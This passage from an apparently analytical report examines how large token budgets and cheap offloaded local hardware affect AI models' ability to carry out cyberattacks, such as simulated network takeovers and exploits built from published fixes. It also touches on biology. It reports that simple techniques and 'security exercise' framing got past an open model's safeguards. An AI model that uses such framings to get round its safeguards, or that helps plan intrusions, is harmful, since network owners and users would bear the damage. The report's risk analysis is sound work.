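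Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts on The Last Ones. The ten attempts used at most a billion tokens in total, an average of at most 333 million per success. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, which halves that figure. A failed attempt on a real network might alert the owner and end the whole effort, whereas the failures in this simulation only used up tokens.

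### Time helps only a model good enough to use it

AISI says that until recently, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches. This changed with models from about November 2025 onwards, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Older models given the same budgets and similar software also improved, but by less. AISI can't say exactly how much of the change is due to the models and how much to the software around them.

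In their study of seven benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues looked more closely at where the curves flatten. They counted a curve as flat if, near the largest budget, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the narrow cyber tasks, none of the ten models' curves had flattened at 50 million tokens, not even that of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. On The Last Ones, two of the five curves had flattened by 100 million. One belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The other belonged to the later version of Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps. This qualifies AISI's earlier finding of no plateau, though only Sonnet 4.5's result would discourage a patient attacker.

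Comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, which came out two months later, shows roughly how much time a better model saves. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase in tokens, and it would need six more to match Mythos Preview's average of 22. If the trend continued, that would take about a billion tokens, ten times the largest budget AISI tried. Even then, Opus 4.6 might not complete the attack, because the last steps may need skills it lacks.

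A large budget does little for a model that isn't capable enough, as results on AISI's second range show. The range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the earlier paper averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. A few months later, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

The latest results come from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median successful run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429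 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6 Astra got the same result as GPT-6.2 Astra but needed 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much money, so extra time fully made up for the difference in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, may have been too weak to succeed on any budget. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI acknowledges it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

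Zero Energy was easier than a real target in two important ways. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an intruder would be after first breaking in. The network also had automated security controls but no team watching it. A 42.6-hour run would give a security team nearly two days to notice the intrusion, and the test can't show how often they would. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. Someone using the public version would have to get past those safeguards first, and more running time doesn't in itself help with that.

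### Does defence gain as much as attack?

Longer runs would be less worrying if they helped defenders as much as attackers. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested this in *Beyond Success Rate* by running models on attack and defence tasks, with the same software around the models in both. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. In the defence test, models searched a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two past attacks.

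Kassianik and colleagues limited spending to $2.10 per task in the runs shown here. They worked out from the records what each model would have scored with a $0.80 limit.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain (points) | Defence score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0 |
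| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 |

They also doubled the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash to $4.20 on the defence test, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They conclude from results like these that attack improves with extra compute, while defensive investigation depends more on using tools well. They argue that a larger budget gives an attacker more chances to recover from a false start, whereas an investigator often spends it on more searches after already missing the key evidence.

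The numbers support a weaker conclusion. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each gained least on the test where they already scored above 90% and had little room to improve. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash started from similar scores on both tests, so the contrast depends largely on one model. A message limit also cut short 14 of its 93 defence runs at the higher budget, which may have hidden some improvement. The defence questions have been public for years, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned at least half the points without seeing the logs, which suggests that their training data included some of the answers.

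Besides investigating attacks afterwards, a company can search its own software for flaws before anyone else does. This is much the same task as the attacker's, so it should gain from long runs in a similar way. But defenders then have to fix what they find on every affected machine, while an attacker may need only one flaw.

In the attack tests, most models stopped improving on Cybench after about 50 tool uses, but DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, was still solving new challenges after more than 800. It reached 86%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. On challenges of this size, a weaker model can make up much of the gap by taking many more steps.

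### Software, medicine and biology

Results from cyberattack tests may not carry over to other work. AISI says METR's results suggest that the gains at high token budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks. The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro in the previous section also suggests this. But AISI found that scores on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens, so most of the gain may come at smaller budgets. Much larger jobs can make use of far more tokens. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

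McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them found the answer. The ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50% to 78% on the medical questions of HealthBench. But the gain was only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where models write and run programs, and three of the newest models did worse with the short runs on FrontierMath. So fresh attempts help more with questions that a model answers from knowledge than with tasks that build on earlier work, which need long runs.

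But fresh attempts are of limited use to someone who can't tell which answer is right, as the previous section showed. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so their scores dropped when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer. This limit matters for biological weapons because a user without expert knowledge has no quick way to check the advice.

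None of the seven benchmarks in this study measures help with biological or chemical weapons, and neither do AISI's studies of larger budgets. The closest is HealthBench, where larger budgets hardly helped, but it tests medical advice rather than laboratory work, and the models had no tools. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the flat scores could also come from the way they ran the models or from the AI judge that graded the answers. AISI considers it an open question whether extra compute helps less where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. If it does, a patient user would gain less in biology than in cyberattack, but so far this conclusion rests more on reasoning than on data.

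## How can a small computer run a model larger than its memory?

Offloading lets a computer run a model larger than its memory, and it works well with mixture-of-experts models because they use few of their weights at a time. But it is slow. For models with hundreds of billions of weights, published speeds on single machines range from one token every five seconds to 28 tokens a second.

### Why moving weights takes longer than arithmetic

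A processor has to read the active weights again for every token it generates, because its small internal memory can't hold billions of them. It does very little arithmetic with each weight.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) analyzes an ordinary processor that performs about a trillion operations a second and reads about 50 gigabytes a second from main memory. To stay busy, the processor would need to perform 20 operations on each byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations, so the processor performs only four operations per byte and spends about 80% of its time waiting for data.

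The mismatch is larger on a data-centre chip. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) lists 989 trillion operations a second and 3,350 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth for Nvidia's H100, or 295 operations per byte. When the chip generates text for one user from a model with 4-bit weights, it uses about 1.4% of its arithmetic capacity.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the roofline model. If a chip can perform P operations and read B bytes per second, and a task involves I operations per byte, the chip's speed is at most

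min(P, B × I)

Prefill (reading the input) performs many more operations per byte moved than decode (generating the output), because each weight loaded is used for many tokens at once. For one Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) found that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

For a single user, writing speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the machine can read per second:

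tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, occupies 35 gigabytes. If the model uses every weight for each token, a computer that reads 50 gigabytes a second generates about 1.4 tokens a second. Doubling the memory speed would nearly double that rate, while a faster processor would hardly help.

### Model design, quantisation and offloading

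A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the computer has less to read. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, those 17 billion take up 8.5 gigabytes, so the same computer could generate about six tokens a second if it had room for the whole model. That is four times its speed with the 70-billion-weight model, even though Qwen3.5 is almost six times as large.

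The approximation slightly overstates the speed of mixture-of-experts models. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary model that should have run at about the same speed. The mixture-of-experts model was 10% slower on an Apple M2 chip and 31% slower on a small Nvidia board with less bandwidth.

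Quantisation also reduces the number of bytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model a quarter of the size and up to four times as fast.

Offloading lowers the bandwidth instead, because the weights have to cross a slower connection. In *Tideway*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a desktop whose solid-state disk (SSD) delivered 6.8 gigabytes a second, while the link from main memory to the graphics card carried 57.6. A graphics card's own memory can deliver about 1,000. If the desktop had to read all of Qwen3.5's active weights from the disk for each token, it would write 0.8 tokens a second. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight model described earlier, has about 58 gigabytes of active weights, so each token would take 8.5 seconds. Practical systems are faster because they keep the most useful weights in memory.

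### One token's path through a laptop

Researchers developed the main techniques several years ago. FlexGen, by Sheng and colleagues (2023), divides a model's data between graphics card, main memory and disk, and processes many requests together. *LLM in a Flash*, by Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), loads only the weights used for each token from flash storage, the kind used in SSDs. Eliseev and Mazur (2023) adapted offloading to mixture-of-experts models by keeping recently used experts in memory and predicting which ones the next layer will use.

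*DeepInfer-Mac* (Li, 2026) used these ideas to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with 748 billion weights, on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. The quantised model takes up 338 GiB on the laptop's SSD (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Only the weights that every token uses stay in memory permanently, and they take up 7.6 GiB. They include attention, which relates a token to the earlier text, and the routers, which pick the experts. Another 4.5 GiB of memory holds recently used experts. Everything else stays on the SSD, including 114 GiB of lookup tables from which each token needs only a few rows.

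The model has 40 layers, each with 384 experts to choose from. For each new token, the laptop goes through the same steps in every layer:

1. It runs the attention and the router with weights already in memory, and the router picks six experts.
2. It checks which of the six are in memory and starts to read the others from the SSD, at 12 to 20 megabytes each.
3. It runs the experts it already has while the others arrive, and then runs those.
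4. It combines the results and passes them to the next layer.

By the end, the laptop has used 240 of the model's 15,360 experts. It can't read all 240 at once, because a router can't pick its experts until the previous layer has finished. Li's program predicts which experts the next layer will probably need and fetches them in advance.

Li approximates the time per token as

T_token ≈ T_compute + D_miss / B_SSD − T_overlap

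Here D_miss is the number of bytes the laptop has to fetch from the disk, B_SSD is the disk's reading speed, and T_overlap is the reading time that overlaps with other work. More memory for experts lowers D_miss, and good guesses raise T_overlap.

The 240 experts add up to about 3.3 GiB, based on the sizes Li lists. In a controlled comparison that began with some experts already in memory, the laptop read 2.0 GiB per token from the disk, so memory supplied more than a third. The laptop wrote 0.77 tokens a second when it computed and read in turn, 0.92 when it did both at the same time, and 1.11 when it also guessed ahead. Wrong guesses increased reading by only 5%.

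Complete requests started with no experts in this cache, and the laptop wrote 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. A 500-token answer, roughly a page, would take 12 to 40 minutes. The laptop also needed 309 seconds to read a 3,764-token prompt before it wrote anything. The program used less than 17 GiB of memory in Li's samples, but other applications were open and the operating system was moving data between memory and disk, so the test doesn't show that the laptop had memory to spare.

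### Measured speeds on single machines

A good desktop is about ten times as fast. *PagedMoE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 8.89 tokens a second on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card. The graphics card handles the parts of the model that every token uses, and the main processor runs the experts. The system keeps 24 GiB of experts in memory and the other experts on an SSD.

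With every expert at 4 bits, 57% of the expert data the desktop needed was already in memory, but the desktop still spent half its time waiting for the disk. To shorten the wait, PagedMoE fetches experts at different precisions, averaging 2.5 bits. The model combines the chosen experts' outputs in a weighted sum, and PagedMoE uses more bits for experts that have more weight in that sum or lose more accuracy from rounding.

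PagedMoE also stores each expert so that the first bits of every weight form a rough version and each further bit refines it. If the rough version is already in memory, the system fetches only the missing bits. Together, these changes cut disk reads from 1.53 to 0.69 GiB per token and raised the speed from 5.7 to 8.89 tokens a second. Another large model, GLM5.2, reached 2.64 tokens a second.

A machine with enough main memory can avoid the disk. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used two AMD server processors, 1.15 terabytes of main memory and two RTX 5090 cards. The memory has a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes a second because the processors read from 24 modules in parallel. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, ran at 21.5 tokens a second in its original 8-bit form and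 at 28 in a 4-bit version.

These two results also show that the bandwidth approximation can overestimate a speedup. The 4-bit version needs 404 gigabytes instead of about 671, so it should run 1.66 times as fast if reading weights took all the time. But the experts account for only about 60% of the time per token. If only that part shrinks, the model should run 1.31 times as fast, which is close to the measured 1.30.

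Smaller models run well on modest machines. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports running a 35-billion-weight model at about 20 tokens a second on a 24-gigabyte machine, using 3 GiB of active memory. Willison (2026) collected reports of hobbyists trying much larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on an iPhone and the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory.

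| Machine | Model (weights) | Tokens per second | Time for 1,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, 24 GB | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (748 billion) | 0.21–0.72 | 23–79 minutes | Li |
| iPhone | Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 0.6 | 28 minutes | Willison |
| Apple M4 Max, 128 GB | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | about 1.7 | 10 minutes | Willison |
| Desktop, 64 GB, RTX 5090 | GLM5.2 | 2.64 | 6 minutes | Lin and colleagues, *PagedMoE* |
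| Desktop, 64 GB, RTX 5090 | Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 8.89 | 2 minutes | Lin and colleagues, *PagedMoE* |
| 24 GB machine | unnamed model (35 billion) | about 20 | 50 seconds | Lin and colleagues, *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* |
| Server, 1.15 TB, two RTX 5090s | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion), 8-bit | 21.5 | 47 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
| Server, 1.15 TB, two RTX 5090s | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion), 4-bit | 28 | 36 seconds | Wang and colleagues |

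The times in the table exclude reading the input. Writing also slows down as the text grows. With 128,000 tokens of earlier text, the server's speed on the 4-bit model fell from 28 to 19 tokens a second.

Wang and colleagues call their server low-cost but don't give its price. At their estimate of about $3 per gigabyte, 1.15 terabytes of main memory would cost around $3,500, but quotes for complete computers suggest a much higher price for the whole machine. In the Tideway study, Wang and colleagues found prebuilt desktops with up to 128 GiB of memory for less than $10,000, but the cheapest with 256 GiB cost about $26,000, and the cheapest with 512 GiB about $41,000. They note that AI demand has driven up memory prices. A machine that can hold the 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 in memory therefore probably costs tens of thousands of dollars, more than the small group in this report's first section would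 spend.

Far more people own something like the PagedMoE desktop. The Tideway study found that in each of three sets of computers with an RTX 5090, 64% to 84% had between 16 and 64 GiB of memory, and at most 11% had more than 128 GiB. So for most individuals, running one of the largest open models means reading it from a disk.

### What low precision costs

Rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the model's answers and can do more damage than some test scores show. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) cites evaluations in which 4-bit models lost only a point or two on standard tests. Its own 4-bit agents got the same final scores as the originals on simulated customer service, but some made many more failed attempts to use their software tools. These failures didn't lower the scores because the test allows ten per task and the agents usually recovered. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight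 LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on tasks in real applications.

Larger losses begin at about 3 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish and concluded that nobody should run them as agents below 3 bits. These losses may not show up on short tests. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, cites a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, that scored 96.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. In published results on DeepSWE, a software engineering test where each task takes about 150 tool calls, the same version solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. None of the earlier versions at 3 bits or below solved more than 72% as many.

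Kim found a way to avoid most of this loss. Many quantisation methods choose how to round the weights by checking the model's predictions on short pieces of web text. Kim instead used records of the original model working as an agent, and counted errors only on the tokens the model itself had written. The resulting 3-bit and 2.5-bit versions solved 47 and 46 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, compared with 44 for the original, a difference within the noise. The 2-bit version solved 33. Kim tested a single model with one attempt per task, but the result suggests that much of the loss at 3 bits came from the rounding method. The 3-bit file is 10.1 gigabytes, so it fits on many consumer graphics cards without offloading. It ran at 89 tokens a second on a professional card.

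Nobody has shown that the much larger models in the table keep their abilities this well. The experts in Li's converted model average about 3.3 bits per weight, including their scale factors, and Li did not measure how much the conversion reduced quality. In an older check, the converted model's next token matched that of DeepSeek's own service 87% of the time, but the two came from different releases, so this is weak evidence about the effect of rounding. Lin and colleagues did test quality with PagedMoE, and Qwen3.5 at an average of 2.5 bits scored 52.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 54.6% at full precision. However, they used only short tests, and Kim's examples show that a model can pass short tests and still do badly on long tasks.

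Quantisation may also make a model's reasoning longer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested this on several models. With a common rounding method called GPTQ, a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model wrote 4% more tokens at 4 bits than it did before quantisation, and 19% more at 3 bits. With another method, HQQ, it wrote 4% more at 4 bits and 60% more at 3. Going from 4 bits to 3 should make each token up to a third faster to write. This more than offsets the extra tokens with GPTQ, but with HQQ the whole answer would take about 15% longer. In a 4-billion-weight model, two of the four 3-bit methods nearly quadrupled the length of the reasoning.

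### Long inputs and electricity

Offloading slows down the reading of a long input, which is normally the fast part. Each token uses only a few experts, but thousands of tokens together use almost all of them, so nearly the whole model has to pass through the processor before the model can produce its first word.

Li's laptop read its 3,764-token prompt at about 12 tokens a second. According to Kim, an agent on DeepSWE works with a median of 92,000 tokens, which would take about two hours to read at that speed. The agent can keep the results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't need to reread everything at every step, but every new file or long program output adds to the wait.

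Part of the delay comes from poor use of memory. The Tideway system splits long inputs into chunks of about 8,000 tokens and runs each chunk through all the layers in order. Most software makes room for new experts by deleting the least recently used ones from memory. When it repeatedly runs through a model too large for memory, it deletes each expert shortly before the next chunk needs it. On a desktop with enough memory for 44% of the experts, existing programs fetched 86% to 99% of the expert data from the SSD. Wang and colleagues cut this to 52% by keeping a fixed set of experts in memory.

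The model in this test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, takes up 155 GiB, which the SSD can read in about 24 seconds. An input of 32,000 tokens is processed in four chunks, each requiring another pass through the model, so disk reads alone would take more than a minute and a half with no weights kept in memory, and about 50 seconds at Tideway's 52%. The server with 1.15 terabytes of memory processes an input of the same length in 30 seconds, even though its model is four times as large, because it streams the weights from main memory.

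Reading from a disk also takes more energy than reading from memory. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (Kyung, Yun and Ahn, 2025) estimates that fetching a bit from an SSD and passing it through a chip's memory takes 26 times as much energy as reading it directly from that memory. In the paper's simulations, keeping DeepSeek-R1's experts on SSDs multiplied the total energy per token by 4.7 to 9.8. For Mixtral, an older and smaller model, the factor was 3.8 to 12.5.

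These simulations describe data-centre machines, where such a penalty would be prohibitive, but it hardly matters for one person. At Kyung and colleagues' figure for reading flash storage, the 2.1 GiB that Li's laptop reads per token would add about half a kilowatt-hour per million tokens. Keeping the laptop running would use most of the electricity. If it draws 30 watts and generates half a token a second, a million tokens take 23 days and about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars in most countries.

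### Many attempts at once

A slow machine gains more from running several attempts at once if it can do more arithmetic while it waits for weights. The 4-bit example at the start of this section needs four operations per byte and the processor can perform 20, so the machine could run five attempts in about the time of one. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Inference by Hiding Offloading Latency with Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a consumer graphics card that can perform about 82 operations per byte, enough for 20 attempts.

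Processing many attempts at once helps more when storage is slower. In the time it takes to load one byte from an SSD, a graphics card can do thousands of operations, which is why FlexGen uses large batches. *TriMoE* (2026) notes that the leading offloading systems still focus on large-batch work, where total output matters more than the wait for any one answer. But each attempt also needs memory for its own text, so a small machine soon runs out.

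Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches because different attempts pick different experts. Suppose each token picks k of n experts at random. A batch of b tokens then needs, on average,

n × (1 − (1 − k/n)^b)

different experts in each layer. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where k = 6 and n = 384, ten attempts need about 56 experts instead of 60, which saves almost nothing. A hundred attempts need about 304 instead of 600, and a thousand need all 384 instead of 6,000. Attempts at the same problem probably overlap more than random ones, so the real savings may start earlier.

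Measurements on the server fit this pattern. Running two requests at once raised its total output by 56%, mainly because the graphics card could work on one while the processors worked on the other. Running six at once raised it by only 61%, so each request ran at about a quarter of the speed it would have reached alone.

Wang and colleagues calculate that loading every expert and processing a large batch makes sense only when the number of attempts exceeds n/(k × m), where m is the share of expert requests that the faster memory can't serve. If the same rule holds for a disk, Li's laptop would need to run about 100 attempts at once, but Li tested only one.

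None of this speeds up a single chain of thought much, because each token depends on the one before. Speculative decoding helps somewhat, but when Wang and colleagues used it to raise total output by up to 2.5 times, they combined it with large batches. Slow machines therefore suit many short, independent attempts better than one long run, which is a drawback for tasks that build on earlier work.

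## Which dangerous tasks could be done slowly on cheap machines?

A cheap machine is fast enough to search software for unknown flaws and to answer questions about laboratory work. It is badly suited to breaking into a defended network, and it can't replace a data centre for research that needs thousands of agents. Agents also work faster on such machines than the speeds in the previous section suggest, because they read far more than they write.

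### How long 100 million tokens take

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network. If a machine had to generate all of them, Li's MacBook Air would need more than six years at 0.5 tokens a second. The PagedMoE desktop would need 130 days at 8.9 tokens a second, and the server with 1.15 terabytes of memory would need 41 days at 28 tokens a second.

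These times are large overestimates because McFadyen and colleagues count input as well as output in the budget. They count an agent's earlier work again at every step, but a machine that stores its results for that text only has to process the new text.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 people used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. Of the 55 billion tokens in these sessions, 95.4% were input that the service had already processed and stored, 4.2% were input it had to process, and 0.3% were output. In the same proportions, a run of 100 million tokens would involve about 650 steps, with 4.2 million tokens of input to process and 340,000 tokens to write.

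| Machine | Writing all 100 million | Writing 340,000 | Processing 4.2 million | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 0.5 tokens a second | 6.3 years | 8 days | 4 days | 12 days |
| Desktop, 8.9 tokens a second | 130 days | 11 hours | 5–10 hours | 16–20 hours |
| Server, 28 tokens a second | 41 days | 3.4 hours | 1–6.5 hours | 4.5–10 hours |

The laptop's processing time is based on the 12 tokens a second that Li measured on a long prompt. The desktop's time is a rough estimate that assumes the machine reads all of Qwen3.5's 4-bit weights from a fast disk at every step, which takes 29 seconds. Its upper figure assumes the machine also reads them again for every 8,000 tokens of new input. The server's lower figure is based on the speed it reached on a 32,000-token input, and its upper figure adds 30 seconds per step.

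Zhu and colleagues measured median writing speeds of about 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, so a single agent on the server would write at roughly 60% to 80% of those speeds.

Other data show similar splits. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites figures for GitHub's Copilot programming agent, whose median request had 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them stored, and 247 output tokens. *TokTier* (2026) analyzes a public set of records from agents working without a person, in which 94.2% of the input was stored.

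An owner might do better than the table suggests. Commercial services delete stored results when a user is away too long. SyFI's *TraceLab*, the website for the same data, reports that 97% to 98% of the input was stored when an agent continued by itself, but only 83% to 84% when it had waited for a person. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the input that had to be processed to these deletions. A private machine that kept all stored results would process about a million new tokens instead of 4.2 million, and the laptop would finish that part in a day.

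The runs could take much longer if the agent writes more or the machine runs short of memory. People use these agents for everyday programming, and an agent attacking a network may reason more before each step. If it wrote ten times as much, the laptop would need 12 weeks, the desktop almost five days and the server about a day and a half. The machine also needs memory to store its results from processing earlier text. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' data had 119,000 tokens of earlier text, while the longest prompt in Li's timed requests had only 3,764. A laptop with no room to store these results would have to process all 95 million tokens again, which would take three months. The laptop's 12 days are therefore the least certain figure in the table, and nobody has shown that such a run would work.

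### Renting the same tokens

Renting is so cheap that saving money is rarely a good reason to buy a slow machine. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for stored input. With the same discount, 100 million tokens of GLM-5.2 would cost about $21. The leading closed models cost tens of dollars more. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded would have cost $73 per 100 million tokens at list prices, and Peng and colleagues paid $57 per 100 million tokens for Claude.

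Lin and colleagues also ran GLM5.2 on their desktop, at 2.64 tokens a second, so renting and owning can be compared for the same model. By the method above, the desktop would take about 50 hours for 100 million tokens. Suppose it cost $5,000 and drew 600 watts, with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each run would then cost $6 in electricity, $15 less than renting. The desktop would pay for itself after about 340 runs, or nearly two years without a break, and by then rental prices would probably have fallen a lot. Without the discount for stored input, however, renting would cost $141 per run, and the desktop would pay for itself in 11 weeks.

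Even companies with data-centre chips may save nothing per token. Peng and colleagues followed one developer who used Claude for four weeks and then GLM models on the company's own servers for another four. The company's servers cost $2.83 per million tokens, five times as much as Claude with its discount, because servers cost money even when idle. The total cost was still 40% lower than with Claude when other staff shared the servers, but it would have been 44% higher if they had been reserved for this developer, as they would be for a lone user. The local setup also seemed to produce worse code, since 75% of the developer's changes were repairs, compared with 46% using Claude. This isn't strong evidence, because the study followed only one developer and both the model and the software around it changed at once.

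Even someone who already owns a suitable laptop would save less than $20 by waiting 12 days. The better reason to choose a slow machine is to avoid depending on a supplier, who can refuse a request or close an account.

For now, independence is less useful than it sounds, because services that host open models refuse few requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also met little resistance. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers in a test environment. They described the work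 as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. If hosting companies screened requests more strictly, more people would have a reason to accept the delay of running a model at home.

### What slowness does to a task

Whether a delay matters depends on five features of a task. The first is whether a program can check the answers, because if it can, a machine can work unattended for weeks and stop when it succeeds. Another is how many steps must be done in order, which determines whether more machines would help. They would help with a search of many programs but not with a single 650-step attack.

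A late answer can be useless if the task has a deadline, and when a defender reacts, the attacker faces a deadline without knowing when it is. Slow answers matter less when the task involves lengthy physical work. If a laboratory procedure takes weeks, a model that needs an hour to answer adds little to the total time.

| Task | Cheap to check? | Steps in order | Deadline | Defender reacts? | Physical work | Cost of slowness |
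|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown software flaws | Usually | Some, but searches can run separately | None known in advance | Not to the search itself | None | Low |
| Exploiting a published fix | Yes | Many | Days to weeks | Yes, by updating | None | High against quick updaters |
| Live intrusion | Partly | Many | Until someone notices | Yes | None | High |
| Advice on biological weapons | No | Few for the model | Usually none | Rarely | Weeks or more | Low |
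| Large-scale AI research | Often only by experiment | Many, along many paths | Competitors' progress | No | Large computing experiments | Prohibitive |

The ratings describe only how much slowness hinders each task. Even if slowness hinders a task very little, the task may still be hard, and current open models may not be able to do it.

### Searching for unknown flaws

Software flaws can survive for many years, so a slow search has time to succeed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that automated testing tools had missed for years. Willison highlights two others from the same account that were 15 and 20 years old. When flaws last that long, it hardly matters whether a search takes a day or a month. The attacker can also work on a private copy of the software, where failed attempts don't alert anyone.

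But defenders can search with faster machines and better models, so old flaws may no longer last. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox through 2025 and 423 in April 2026. A slow attacker using a weaker model would therefore have to find flaws that Mozilla's search missed. The attacker has a better chance with software whose owners can't afford such a search or haven't done one yet, and the delay matters little there.

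After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to take control of something. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had models write exploits for QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan warned that the equivalent programs in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex, and that nobody could be certain of success there without using the tokens to find out. Other researchers have since tried, and succeeded on Firefox but not on Chrome.

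### Published fixes and the race to update

When a company releases a fix for a software flaw, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't yet received the update. The time between a fix's release and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn published fixes into exploits. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. At the time, Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship these fixes to users. On Microsoft Windows, whose source code isn't public, the model produced 8 exploits from 21 fixes at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and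 it forces a restart on day 11.

Xiao and colleagues attacked only one component of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, which isn't open. Ament and colleagues attacked the whole browser with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3. That model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

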